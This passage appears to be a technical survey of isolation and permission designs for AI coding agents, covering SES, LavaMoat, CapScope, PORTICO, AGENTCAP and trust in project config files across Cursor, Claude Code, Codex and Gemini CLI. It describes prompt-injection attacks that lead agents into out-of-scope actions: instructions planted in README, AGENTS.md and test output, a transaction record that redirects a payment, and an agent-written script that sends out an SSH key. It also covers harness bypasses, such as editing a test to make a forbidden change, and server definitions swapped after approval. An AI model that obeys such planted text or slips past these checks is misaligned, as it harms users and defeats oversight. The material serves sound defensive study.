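For code that runs repeatedly, the loader can call `get()` with an ID, and the runtime may reuse a Worker it started earlier under that ID. If the programmer changes the code but keeps the ID, the old version may run. Cloudflare suggests computing the ID from a hash of the code and its configuration. This digest serves as a cache label, so changing it gets a new Worker without triggering a new approval decision. Including the configuration in the hash still has a security benefit, because otherwise a running Worker could keep a binding the loader no longer supplies.

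Such a hash can also miss some of the code that runs. Cloudflare offers a library that downloads packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and combines them with the script while the loader is running. The documentation's example requests version `^4.0.0` of a package, which means 4.0.0 or any later release of version 4. When the package's author publishes a new release, different code will run, but a hash of the script and that request will stay the same. The loader would need to hash the combined output instead.

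### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript restricts code within a single engine instance. The *SES* library adds it to existing engines, and its developers are proposing Hardened JavaScript to the committee that standardises JavaScript. The library continues work from Google's Caja project. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, and Agoric, which runs smart contracts, rely on it.

In ordinary JavaScript, all the code in a program shares the same built-in objects. Every array, for example, gets its `map` method from one object, `Array.prototype`. A harmful package can spy on code it has no other connection to by replacing `map` with a version that also copies each array it processes. SES's `lockdown()` function freezes these shared objects so that no later code can alter them. It doesn't remove powerful functions such as `fetch`, so the program that calls `lockdown()` keeps all its own access.

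The untrusted code runs in a *Compartment*, whose own global object includes the frozen built-ins but not `fetch` or the other magic names. SES also disables `Date.now` and `Math.random`, because two programs that should be separate could use them to communicate. Every JavaScript function inherits, through its prototype, a reference to a constructor that can build new functions from text. A function passed in from outside could therefore let the script run code with the outside program's globals, so SES replaces that constructor with one that only throws errors.

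The host then passes in the objects it has chosen:

```
lockdown();
const getMonth = harden(
  month => querySales(password, month));
const box = new Compartment({
  globals: { getMonth },
  __options__: true
});
box.evaluate(agentCode);
```

The script can call `getMonth` but cannot look inside it to find `password`. The `harden` function freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties and prototypes, so code that receives the object cannot replace its methods. Hardening does not change what those methods do when called, so the object can still be harmful. A counter in one of the SES examples still counts up after it is hardened, and a hardened function that deletes files would still delete them.

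SES's guarantees are strongest for code that receives no objects. Such code cannot read or send anything, alter shared built-ins or measure time. The documentation describes these programs as useful only as "glorified calculators". Once the host supplies an object, the host's programmer is responsible for what that object allows.

### LavaMoat: a policy for each package

JavaScript programs usually contain far more third-party code than code written by their own authors. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites research in which the average npm package relied on 79 others from 40 maintainers. LavaMoat, a set of tools from MetaMask, uses SES to restrict each package separately. Its plugin for webpack, a program that combines JavaScript files for the browser, wraps every module in a Compartment and gives it only what its package's policy allows.

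If the sales report used a package called `totals`, which in turn used `csv-reader`, part of the policy might look like this:

```
"totals": {
  "globals": { "console.log": true },
  "packages": { "totals>csv-reader": true }
},
"totals>csv-reader": {
  "builtin": { "fs.readFileSync": true }
}
```

`totals` may print and may import `csv-reader`, which may read files. Only `csv-reader` can call the file-reading function directly. The longer name records how the program came to include the package. According to LavaMoat's *Using Policies*, this stops a malicious package from getting another package's permissions by copying its name.

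The policy is coarser than a reference to one folder. It allows `csv-reader` to call `readFileSync` but does not limit which files the function may open, so the package could still read the user's SSH key. LavaMoat also leaves the application's own code unrestricted. If an agent's script counts as part of the application, the host has to put it in a Compartment separately.

LavaMoat generates the policy by scanning the packages and recording what each one uses. When a package changes, the developer runs the scan again and compares the new policy with the old one. Suppose an update to `totals`, a package that adds numbers, introduces a call to `fetch`. The call fails under the old policy because the package's Compartment has no `fetch`, but regenerating the policy automatically permits it. The protection therefore depends on someone reviewing the difference and questioning whether `totals`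 needs network access. The reviewer can deny access with an entry in a second file, `policy-override.json`, which takes precedence over later scans.

An automatic scan can undo the control if nobody reads the result. At MetaMask, an automatic check fails when an update needs a policy change, and a developer can then ask a bot to generate the new policy. Policy reviewers look at the change, but their approval was not mandatory when MetaMask introduced the process.

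No digest is involved, so an update that needs no new permissions requires no new decision. This reduces the review work, but it also means that a new release of `totals` that returns false sums passes without review. Cornelissen and Balliu measured the work for NodeShield, their own system, which has seven broad permissions such as "network" and "file-system". Developers had to review less than one permission per package update on average, and between 0 and 13 for a new package. LavaMoat's policies name individual functions, so its reviewers probably have more to read.

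### What each design trusts, and what it cannot run

With Dynamic Workers, the trusted computing base includes V8, Cloudflare's runtime and the loader. A one-off Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same thread as its loader, so their separation depends on software rather than separate machines. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in hypervisors, the programs that separate virtual machines. They list further defences, including a second sandbox around the first, memory protection enforced by the processor, and applying V8 security patches within hours of their release. These are the company's own descriptions, and they include no attack tests or failure rates.

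SES also relies on the engine and requires more of it. The engine must follow the JavaScript standard exactly, because any unexpected feature that exposes a changeable object could break the separation. SES also relies on all code that ran before `lockdown()`, so LavaMoat requires the lockdown script to load first and unmodified. LavaMoat's webpack plugin relies on webpack as well. SES can't stop a script from running forever or filling the memory, whereas Code Mode gives each script its own Worker and, by default, a 30-second limit. The two approaches work together. According to OtterSec's *MetaMask Snaps*, MetaMask's plug-ins run behind several layers, the second of which is LavaMoat.

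SES should start new code faster, since `lockdown()` runs once and a new Compartment does not start another engine, but its documentation includes no timings. A Dynamic Worker starts in a few milliseconds. Each one-off Worker beyond the 1,000 a month included in the plan also costs $0.002, plus processor time.

Varda and colleagues call the need to write JavaScript "the only catch" compared with containers. Dynamic Workers also accept Python, which starts much more slowly, and WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs. But Crabbox, a third-party tool that can use Dynamic Workers, does not support a Unix shell, SSH or port forwarding there, so an agent that has to run a project's own build commands still needs a container or virtual machine. Cloudflare offers a virtual file system with methods to read, search and edit stored files, which is enough for `report.js` but not for a program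 that expects a real disk.

SES runs most ordinary JavaScript, but it breaks some libraries that assign a new value to a property inherited from a frozen object. A small change to the library usually fixes this. LavaMoat's webpack plugin doesn't support features that load parts of a program later, such as replacing a module while the program is running.

### Objects that give too much, and flaws in the boundary

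A sandbox does not narrow a binding that is too wide. Carey's *Code Mode* describes Cloudflare's own MCP server, which lets generated code call the company's entire programming interface. That suits an agent that manages a whole account, but code that only has to read one setting gets far more access than it needs, unless the user's credentials are themselves limited. A wrapper with one method, like `getMonth`, solves this. LavaMoat's policies can also grant too much access. A developer who allows the whole `process` object and then denies `process.env` has blocked nothing, because permission for the object includes its fields. The developer has to deny `process` and then allow the fields the package needs.

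An object that seems limited can also give access to a more powerful one. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* gives the example of `document.querySelector`, which finds an element on a web page. The element has a property that leads to the whole document, and the document has one that leads to the browser window with all its powers. A package permitted only to find a button can therefore reach everything LavaMoat removed. Miller's membrane would prevent this, but LavaMoat's policy controls only the first object. Reviewers have to know which functions return such objects and refuse to allow those functions.

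Buffers, which hold raw data in Node.js, have a similar problem. Node.js can allocate several buffers from one shared pool of memory, and each buffer exposes a reference to the whole pool, so a package that receives one harmless buffer may be able to read a secret in another. LavaMoat recommends storing secrets in typed arrays or setting the pool size to zero.

The boundary has also had flaws. An outside firm spent four weeks examining SES in June 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerability, but in 2023 the developers fixed a hole that let code in a Compartment use the host's `import` function, even if the host had supplied no objects. SES had failed to block `import` in one position in the syntax. Depending on the host, the code could send out information or run arbitrary code, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-39532*. The developers released corrected versions for six release lines. On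 web pages, an ordinary content security policy, which limits where scripts may come from, probably reduced the risk.

A second flaw, from April 2025, let code inside a Compartment read variables that a web page had declared with `let`, `const` or `class` at the top level of a script. The Compartment replaced the global object, but these variables are not properties of that object, so they stayed visible. A password in a top-level `const`, for example, would have been readable. Version 1.12.0 fixed this, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025). Developers who could not update had to avoid such declarations or use `var`, which puts the name on the global object.

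A May 2026 fix to LavaMoat's enforcement code moved the execution of a dependency to after the policy check, according to LavaMoat's *Changelog*. This suggests that a package could previously start running before LavaMoat had checked whether it was allowed.

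## CapScope, Lingering Authority and AGENTCAP: permissions issued for one task

TACIT, Dynamic Workers and SES all limit what a piece of code can name. In most coding agents, the model instead sends the harness a request, such as to read `sales/march.csv` or run `python report.py`, and the harness carries it out with the user's rights. Three research designs from 2026 keep this arrangement, but the harness first checks each request against a list of permissions for the current task. The harness keeps the list outside the model's conversation, so text that misleads the model cannot add to it directly.

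The three papers call these permissions capabilities, but they use the word more loosely than in the earlier cases. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) states that its system, CapScope, is not an object-capability system, because the model still picks resources by name and the harness then checks whether the name is allowed.

### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

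A CapScope permission is a pair, $\text{Cap}[e,\varphi]$, where $e$ is an effect type (read, write or execute) and $\varphi$ is a predicate, a true-or-false test of the call's arguments. A permission covers a tool call if the tool has effect $e$ and the arguments pass the test. The harness carries out a call only if one of the agent's permissions covers it.

For reading and writing, the test is whether the file lies inside an allowed folder. Suppose the project is in `/work` and an agent may write to `/work/out`:

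```
requested path     canonical path          result
out/summary.txt    /work/out/summary.txt   allowed
out/../report.py   /work/report.py         refused
```

Both requested paths begin with `out/`, so comparing only their text would allow both. CapScope first finds the *canonical path*, the file's real location after following every `..` and symbolic link (a file that points to another file or folder).

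The harness splits a command line into its separate commands and checks the start of each against a list of allowed prefixes. If the list contains `pytest`, a program for running Python tests, `pytest tests/` passes, but `pytest tests/ && git push` fails because no entry matches `git push`. CapScope also refuses commands that insert the output of another command. But it ignores redirections, so an allowed command can send its output to a file that the agent has no permission to write. Search commands such as `grep` can also read files outside the agent's allowed folders.

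Products use similar tests. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the coding agent OpenCode turns an "always allow" answer into a rule such as `git commit *`, which covers every command that starts with `git commit`. Such tests are hard to get right. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents and found that each approved some commands that did things its policy was meant to forbid.

CapScope's main addition is that agents working on the same task can have different permissions. In the paper's example, one agent coordinates a repair, a *runner* runs the tests, and a *patcher* edits the source code. An attacker has planted a test that prints an official-looking notice asking for a new signing key in `src/auth/keys.py`, which would let the attacker forge login tokens. The repair involves editing source files, so a single policy for the whole task would have to allow such edits, and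 the runner could add the key. Under CapScope, the runner reads the notice but can't add the key, because only the patcher can write source files.

A separate model call generates the permissions from the user's request and the project's file names, without access to file contents. The harness sets these permissions as a fixed upper limit for the task. The coordinating agent then requests permissions for each helper, and the harness drops any that exceed the limit.

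Bouras and colleagues added CapScope to Pi, an open-source coding agent, and tested it on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, an instruction file called `AGENTS.md`, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction asked for something plausible that the repair did not need, such as running a project utility. Each combination ran three times on the model qwen3.5-flash, which gave 75 runs per row:

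| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user's full rights | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo`, but this made almost no difference because the attacks relied on ordinary project actions. Under CapScope, the model still requested the planted action in 34 runs, so the improvement came largely from the check, not from the model being more careful. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence which permissions the coordinating agent requests for its helpers, as long as those permissions stay within the task's limit.

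CapScope more than doubled the average time. Agents often repeated a refused request, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial permissions left out a necessary write. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but it never reached the patcher. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time. The experiment covered only five small repairs and one model, and a long refactoring job would probably run into missing permissions more often.

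### Lingering Authority: permissions that end with a step

A CapScope agent keeps its permissions until its session ends, even those it needed for only a minute. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for a temporary permission that remains available after the step that justified it. If the agent later reads text planted by an attacker, that text can lead it to misuse a permission it no longer needs.

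Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, works from a *task contract* that someone writes before the run. The contract lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, the events that end them, and actions that are always forbidden. In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py`. It starts with that file, its test file and the command that runs the test. It then finds that the setting must also pass through `src/serialization.py` and asks for access. The contract has a rule for this, so PORTICO grants a permission with these fields (labels simplified):

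```
tool        read_file
privilege   read
resource    src/serialization.py
effect      inspect_code
purpose     propagate_timeout
phase       patch
grant       ID, epoch, handle
```

The agent receives the *handle*, a short reference such as `g0001:r1`, and uses it to read the file. The handle works much like an entry number in Dennis and Van Horn's C-list. The *epoch* marks the period for which the grant is valid. Once PORTICO closes the grant, the handle stops working, even if the model still has it.

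PORTICO closes a grant when it launches tests itself and they pass, when the software running the workflow reports the end of a subgoal or phase, when the run ends, or when an authenticated person revokes the grant. A statement by the model that the subgoal is complete does not close the grant. The model also cannot reopen a closed grant by asking again, because reopening requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

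In the main experiments, Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted each task five times. In 17 scenarios with tempting forbidden files nearby, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run. A fixed list of allowed tools reduced the violation rate to 82% and a sandbox reduced it to 86%, while PORTICO recorded no violations. The same contract defined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so its zero is weaker evidence than it looks. On 37 coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, while the fixed list and the sandbox each completed 180. A version of PORTICO that could not grant extra permissions completed only 21%.

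To test revocation separately, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all 10 runs. When the agent then tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. That difference follows almost directly from the two designs, but the completed runs show that revocation need not interfere with the agent's work.

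PORTICO interfered in some tests on real Python projects. It completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early and gave the agent no way to get it back. Each grant also requires an extra model turn, and someone has to write the contract. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long writing a contract takes.

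### AGENTCAP: a signed token for each call

The system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, AGENTCAP, issues permissions for single calls. Suppose a user asks an agent with banking tools to pay a bill. The agent proposes a call to `send_money` and declares its intent as `pay_bill`. A wrapper around the tools sends the request to a policy engine. The paper's example policy for this tool includes:

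```
action      write
resource    bank_account/transfers
intent      pay_bill, send_payment
trust       at least 0.8
requires    get_balance
lifetime    30 seconds
budget      1 call
protected   recipient
```

The engine makes seven checks and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. AGENTCAP has not suspended the agent.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, here the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
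4. The policy allows the declared intent.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid permissions for any required earlier step, here `get_balance`.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

If all seven pass, the engine signs a token that records the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of uses. The agent presents the token to a gateway in front of the tool. The gateway forwards the call only if the signature verifies, the token is still valid and has a use left, and the agent, action and resource match the token. An agent can pass a token to a helper in the same session, but the helper's version can't last longer or allow more uses than the original.

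The trust score starts at 0.8. A refused request or an abnormal result cuts it by 30%, and a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. AGENTCAP removes the agent's write permissions after two bad results in a row and suspends the agent after three. In the example policy, `send_money` requires a score of 0.8. One refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal results to recover. An attacker who can provoke a single bad request could therefore stop the user's payments for a long time.

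### When the attacker chooses the arguments

Now suppose the agent reads old transactions to find the payee, and one record contains planted text with the attacker's account number. The agent calls `send_money` once, within 30 seconds, to pay that account, and declares its intent as paying a bill. The declared intent doesn't stop the payment, because the model supplies it and the planted text has misled the model. Every limit on the token allows the payment, which is why Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that limiting a permission's scope is not enough.

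AGENTCAP's third check deals with this. The policy marks the user's request as trusted and free text from tools as untrusted. AGENTCAP records the source of each value and rejects a protected argument that only untrusted text supports. If the user's request also contains the account number, the payment can go ahead. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) explains that the check has to look at each argument separately because a web page may properly supply the text of an email but should not determine its recipient.

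Common agent software lacks such a check by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none had a default rule that checked the values in each call and refused unauthorised ones.

A trusted source can still supply the wrong value. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to email their manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on sources alone allowed all 50 test cases of this kind. Their system, which also compares the value with what the user asked for, blocked all 50, but the researchers had given it a correct record of the user's intent.

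AGENTCAP's token doesn't include the recipient, so the design relies on the wrapper to send the same arguments that the engine checked. Ameur and colleagues' system instead computes a digest of the tool name and arguments at approval, computes it again just before the call, and refuses the call if the digests differ.

Even with single-use tokens, an agent that retries after an error may get a new token and repeat an action the user authorised only once, as Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. None of AGENTCAP's seven checks counts earlier payments. Xu and colleagues propose recording each authorisation so that the record survives retries and crashes.

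Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. The table shows results without and with AGENTCAP:

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
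| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without attacks, AGENTCAP lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it stopped about as many attacks as Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy. It also completed more tasks under attack (74.9% compared with 59.6%). Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, which is negligible next to a model call.

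Some of the remaining attacks required only that the model write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy's author had not marked. The researchers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, so real users' requests would fit a policy less well. The researchers also ran each condition only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

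### Expiry, revocation and work already under way

AGENTCAP's tokens expire at a set time, while PORTICO's grants end when a specified event occurs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can stay valid after its task ends, or expire partway through and force a new approval. If people are asked too often, they tire of the requests and choose a broad "remember my approval" option. Ending grants on events fits the work better, but PORTICO needs a contract that names the right events.

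Ending a permission also does not stop everything the permission started. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that has queued a job on another machine. The user cancels the task, the harness revokes the token, and the agent's process exits, yet the queued job can still run. They put a barrier at each service that could carry out the action, so that the service itself rejects work under the old permission. PORTICO has a smaller version of the same problem because a grant can close during a call, so the tool has to check the handle again immediately before it acts.

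### Running a script the agent has just written

Suppose the user allows the command `python report.py`, and the agent writes `report.py` just before running it. Planted text in the sales data has led the agent to add a line that sends the user's SSH key to a website.

CapScope allows the agent to write the script because it is in a permitted folder, and the write check ignores its contents. CapScope then allows the command because it matches a permitted prefix. Once Python starts, the script opens files and network connections without going through the harness, so CapScope checks nothing further. Giving the two jobs to different agents doesn't solve this, because if the patcher writes the script and the runner runs it, an attacker only has to mislead the patcher. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge the problem for `pytest`, which loads the project's own code, and say a sandbox is still necessary.

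PORTICO tries to work out which files and network addresses a command will use. If it cannot classify a command, it denies it or asks for approval. In its own timeout example, the contract lets the agent edit `tests/test_api.py` and run that test. The agent could still change `src/serialization.py` after PORTICO has withdrawn access to that file, by adding code to the test that makes the change and then running the test. PORTICO's guarantee covers only actions that pass through it, which here are the edit and the test run, and the contract permits both.

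An AGENTCAP token could allow the script to run once, starting within 30 seconds, but that run could still last an hour and send a thousand requests. The check on sources can look for an account number in the user's request, but it can't match a newly written program, because the program as a whole appears in no source. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not test coding or shell tasks.

Checking the command more strictly does not help much either. Li's system, ShellPlan, interprets a command once and runs exactly that interpretation without a shell. Its guarantee covers a set of simple programs but not `pytest`, `make` or `npm`, which run project code. ShellPlan asks the user to approve commands that start Python. Li replayed recorded coding sessions under a read-only policy that also permitted `pytest`. ShellPlan allowed 398 commands, and 44 of them, all `pytest` runs, had effects the policy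 forbade.

Another option is to inspect the script. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a check for agents on supercomputers that also reads the commands inside a batch script. This works when the commands are written out in the script, but a Python program can assemble its commands while it runs.

The permission controls who may start the script, with what arguments, how often and until when, but a sandbox has to control what the script does once it is running. If the sandbox lets `report.py` read only the `sales` folder, write only `summary.txt` and use no network, the line that sends the SSH key will fail. CapScope's helpers already run as separate processes, so a harness could give each one a sandbox that matches its permissions, and give the runner read-only access to the source files.

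A digest helps when the script changes after approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reviewed 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five of the advisories, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Binding the approval to the script's digest, as OpenClaw does, forces a new decision after a rewrite. But a script the agent has just written has no earlier approval to compare with, so someone still has to read it and notice the line about the SSH key.

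## Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI: trust in a project's files after they change

CapScope, PORTICO and AGENTCAP check the model's requests. Coding agents also start programs named in project files, without a request from the model. The user usually approves these files once, when first opening the project, but the files can change whenever the user brings in a colleague's work.

### How a project's files start programs

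Programmers usually keep a project in a *repository*, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Contributors add their changes as *commits*, and everyone else downloads them with a command such as `git pull`. Coding agents read some of their settings from files in the repository, so that the whole team gets the same tools. Suppose the sales project includes an MCP server that looks up figures. The team could define it like this:

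```
"sales-data": {
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["tools/sales_server.py"]
}
```

When the user opens the project, the agent runs `python3 tools/sales_server.py` and connects the model to the server's tools. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports tests in which four command-line agents started such servers without a sandbox as soon as the user trusted the folder. The sales server could therefore read the user's SSH key even if the model never called its tools.

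A hook set for the start of a session also runs before the user has typed anything. Environment settings are harder to spot. An *environment variable* is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts. One of them, `PATH`, lists the folders that the system searches for a program. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how a repository's settings for Claude Code could change that list. Claude Code runs Git, the version-control program, at startup to learn about the project. With the changed list, it instead ran a program of the same name from the repository, before the model had responded or the user had approved any command.

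Other variables make Python, Node.js or the Bash shell load extra code. Datadog Security Labs conclude that a list of forbidden variables would always be incomplete, because any program can give a variable its own meaning.

Attackers already use such files. In one campaign that Datadog Security Labs cites, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) then ran tasks from them. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed hooks that Claude Code ran each time someone reopened an affected project.

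The user's approval of the sales server could attach to the server's name, to the whole folder, or to the exact content of the definition. That choice decides which later changes need re-approval:

| Change after approval | Trust in the name | Trust in the folder | Trust in the definition's digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sales-data` starts a different program | runs | runs | asks again |
| The project adds a server with a new name | asks | runs | asks |
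| Someone edits `sales_server.py` | runs | runs | runs |

The digest misses the edited script because the definition contains only the script's name.

### Cursor: approval by name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Until July 2025, it asked the user to approve each MCP server in a project once, and recorded the approval under the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that an attacker could commit a harmless server to a shared repository, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the server's command but keep its name. Cursor would then run the new command without a prompt every time the colleague opened the project. The flaw is also called MCPoison, and its CVE number identifies it in a public list of security flaws.

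As with `totals.py`, the code changed but its name stayed the same. Cursor had shown the user a command and then saved only the name displayed next to it.

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed write access to a repository branch the victim used, or a way to change files on the victim's computer. A coding agent can change files on the user's computer, so text planted in a document could also lead the agent to alter the MCP server definition.

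Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but the researchers tested version 1.3 and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt. The user had to approve or reject the change before it could take effect. An approval therefore covered only the configuration's exact content, so users also had to review edits that made no difference.

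### Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI: trust in a folder

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported a similar problem in the command-line agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). When a user first opened a folder, each agent asked whether they trusted it. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a "yes" also covered every later change to the project's server definitions. If a colleague's commit changed the command behind `sales-data`, the agent ran the new command without asking when the user next opened the project.

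Besides server definitions, Mindgard found nine other ways a changed file could affect Claude Code without re-approval. Some ran commands, and others sent data out or gave the model instructions. In Codex, a project's configuration could also influence the sandbox, the rules for asking permission, and the choice of model provider. A commit could therefore loosen the limits on the agent as well as start a program.

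All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic classified its report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5", and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". According to Mindgard's account of the replies, Anthropic argued that trusting a workspace means trusting what the repository will contain later, and that teams should check changes through code review. OpenAI replied that the user had already trusted the repository, that more prompts would cause approval fatigue, and that several developer tools might each ask about the same change.

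Claude Code did ask for separate approval of each MCP server, but it tied the approval to the server's name, as Cursor had. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* found that version 2.1.63 showed the server's command and arguments in the first prompt but stored approved servers as a plain list of names. Belt approved a harmless server called `helper`, changed its definition to run another script, and restarted Claude Code, which ran the new script without asking. Anthropic closed this report as "Informative" too, reasoning that someone who can change the project's server file already has considerable trust within the project.

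In Adversa AI's tests of Claude Code 2.1.129, a repository could include a settings file that approved its own servers, which skipped the prompt for each one. Pressing Enter once on the folder dialog then started them. Anthropic replied that accepting the dialog means consenting to the full project configuration. Adversa AI did not dispute how much acceptance covers, but argued that users could not tell what they were accepting. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project's server file could run code and offered an option to trust the folder with its servers turned off. The newer dialog included neither the warning nor the option.

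Among the other agents in the comparison, Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor's command-line agent warned about MCP servers but did not list them, and GitHub's Copilot CLI did not mention them. The default answer was "yes" in all four agents.

Anthropic's current documentation fits the position it took in these disputes. According to the November 2026 version, Claude Code shows a trust dialog for each new folder, saves the answer per directory, and prompts separately for the project's MCP servers. A cloned repository cannot approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder, but approvals stored in the repository count after that. The user can clear earlier choices with a reset command, but the documentation mentions no automatic prompt when an approved server's command changes.

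### The arguments over asking again

A practical argument for the companies' position is that anyone who can change a project's server definitions can usually change its tests and build scripts too, and the developer or the agent will probably run those soon afterwards. Asking developers to approve changed servers again would not prevent an attack through those files, and it would add prompts for people who already see many.

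But a changed server definition is more dangerous than a changed test in one respect. The agent can run tests in a sandbox, and OpenAI (2026) requires this in its own use of Codex. In Adversa AI's experiments, the servers ran outside any sandbox and started before the user had given the agent a task.

Mindgard first disputes that the user agreed to all this. A person who trusts a folder sees the files as they are that day, and the dialog does not explain that the answer covers all future commits. Trust the user gave in January also extends to a contractor who joins in July, or a thief who steals a contributor's access token in March. The user cannot limit trust to certain people or dates.

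Code review helps, but a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a server definition when a proposal touches forty files, especially without knowing that the word decides which program starts. Review also covers only what passes through the repository. The malicious npm packages wrote their hooks without any colleague proposing a change. (Those packages were already running code on the developer's machine, so the hooks mainly gave them a way to run again.)

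Mindgard argues that prompts would cause little fatigue because teams rarely edit server and hook definitions once a project is set up, so most users would see none in an ordinary week. This prediction is plausible, but Mindgard gives no count of how often these files change in real repositories. OpenAI's account of its own practice gives some support to prompting users. OpenAI wants low-risk everyday actions to proceed without interruption and riskier ones to stop for review. Starting a program that nobody on the machine has approved seems to be one of the riskier ones.

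Mindgard also points to products that already ask users to confirm trust. It quotes a rule from VS Code's documentation that required users to confirm that they trusted an MCP server when they added it to a workspace "or change its configuration". Microsoft seems to have replaced that rule. According to the November 2026 version of its *MCP configuration reference*, servers defined in a workspace inherit Workspace Trust, VS Code's trust setting for the folder, and only servers from other sources have separate trust decisions. VS Code's June releases made the folder decision easier to postpone by letting users browse a new folder safely and trust it later, according to GitHub (2026).

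Cursor remains a better example, although Check Point tested changed definitions only in version 1.3. Adversa AI's May 2026 comparison covered what Cursor's command-line agent did in a new project, but not what happened when an approved server changed.

The comparison with GitHub Actions is weaker. GitHub Actions runs a repository's automated jobs, and a maintainer may have to approve those triggered by an outsider's proposed change. But this approval comes before the project accepts the change, so it is closer to the code review that Anthropic relies on than to a new prompt on every developer's computer.

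Neither side disputes how the products behave. The companies have a reasonable case that a commit from a trusted contributor does not break the security boundary they chose, but whether that boundary is a good one remains open. The objection about prompt fatigue looks weak for files that seldom change, because a user can reasonably review a prompt that appears twice a year and shows exactly which command is new.

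### Codex: a digest for each hook

OpenAI's Codex uses digests for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects, 0.129.0 began hashing each hook's definition, and 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

The user now makes two decisions. Trusting the project lets Codex load the project's hooks but not run them. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the user must also review and trust the exact definition of each one. Suppose the sales project has this hook (fields simplified):

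```
event      SessionStart
command    python3 .codex/hooks/load_notes.py
message    Loading session notes
```

When the user trusts the hook, Codex records the hash of its definition. If a colleague later changes the command to start `load_all.py`, the hash no longer matches. Codex marks the hook for review and skips it, but the session continues. Codex also displays a warning to open `/hooks`, a screen where the user can see where each hook comes from and trust it or turn it off. Plugin hooks go through the same review, because installing a plugin does not make Codex trust its hooks.

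Skipping a changed hook keeps unapproved code from running, but it can also remove a safeguard. Teams use hooks to check the agent's shell commands and block dangerous ones. If a colleague changes such a hook's definition, even to improve it, Codex runs without the check until the user reviews the new version. A stricter design could stop the agent from running commands until then.

OpenAI calls these checks "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because they do not intercept every shell command. Even when a check runs, if it returns an answer in certain unsupported forms, Codex reports an error and lets the command continue.

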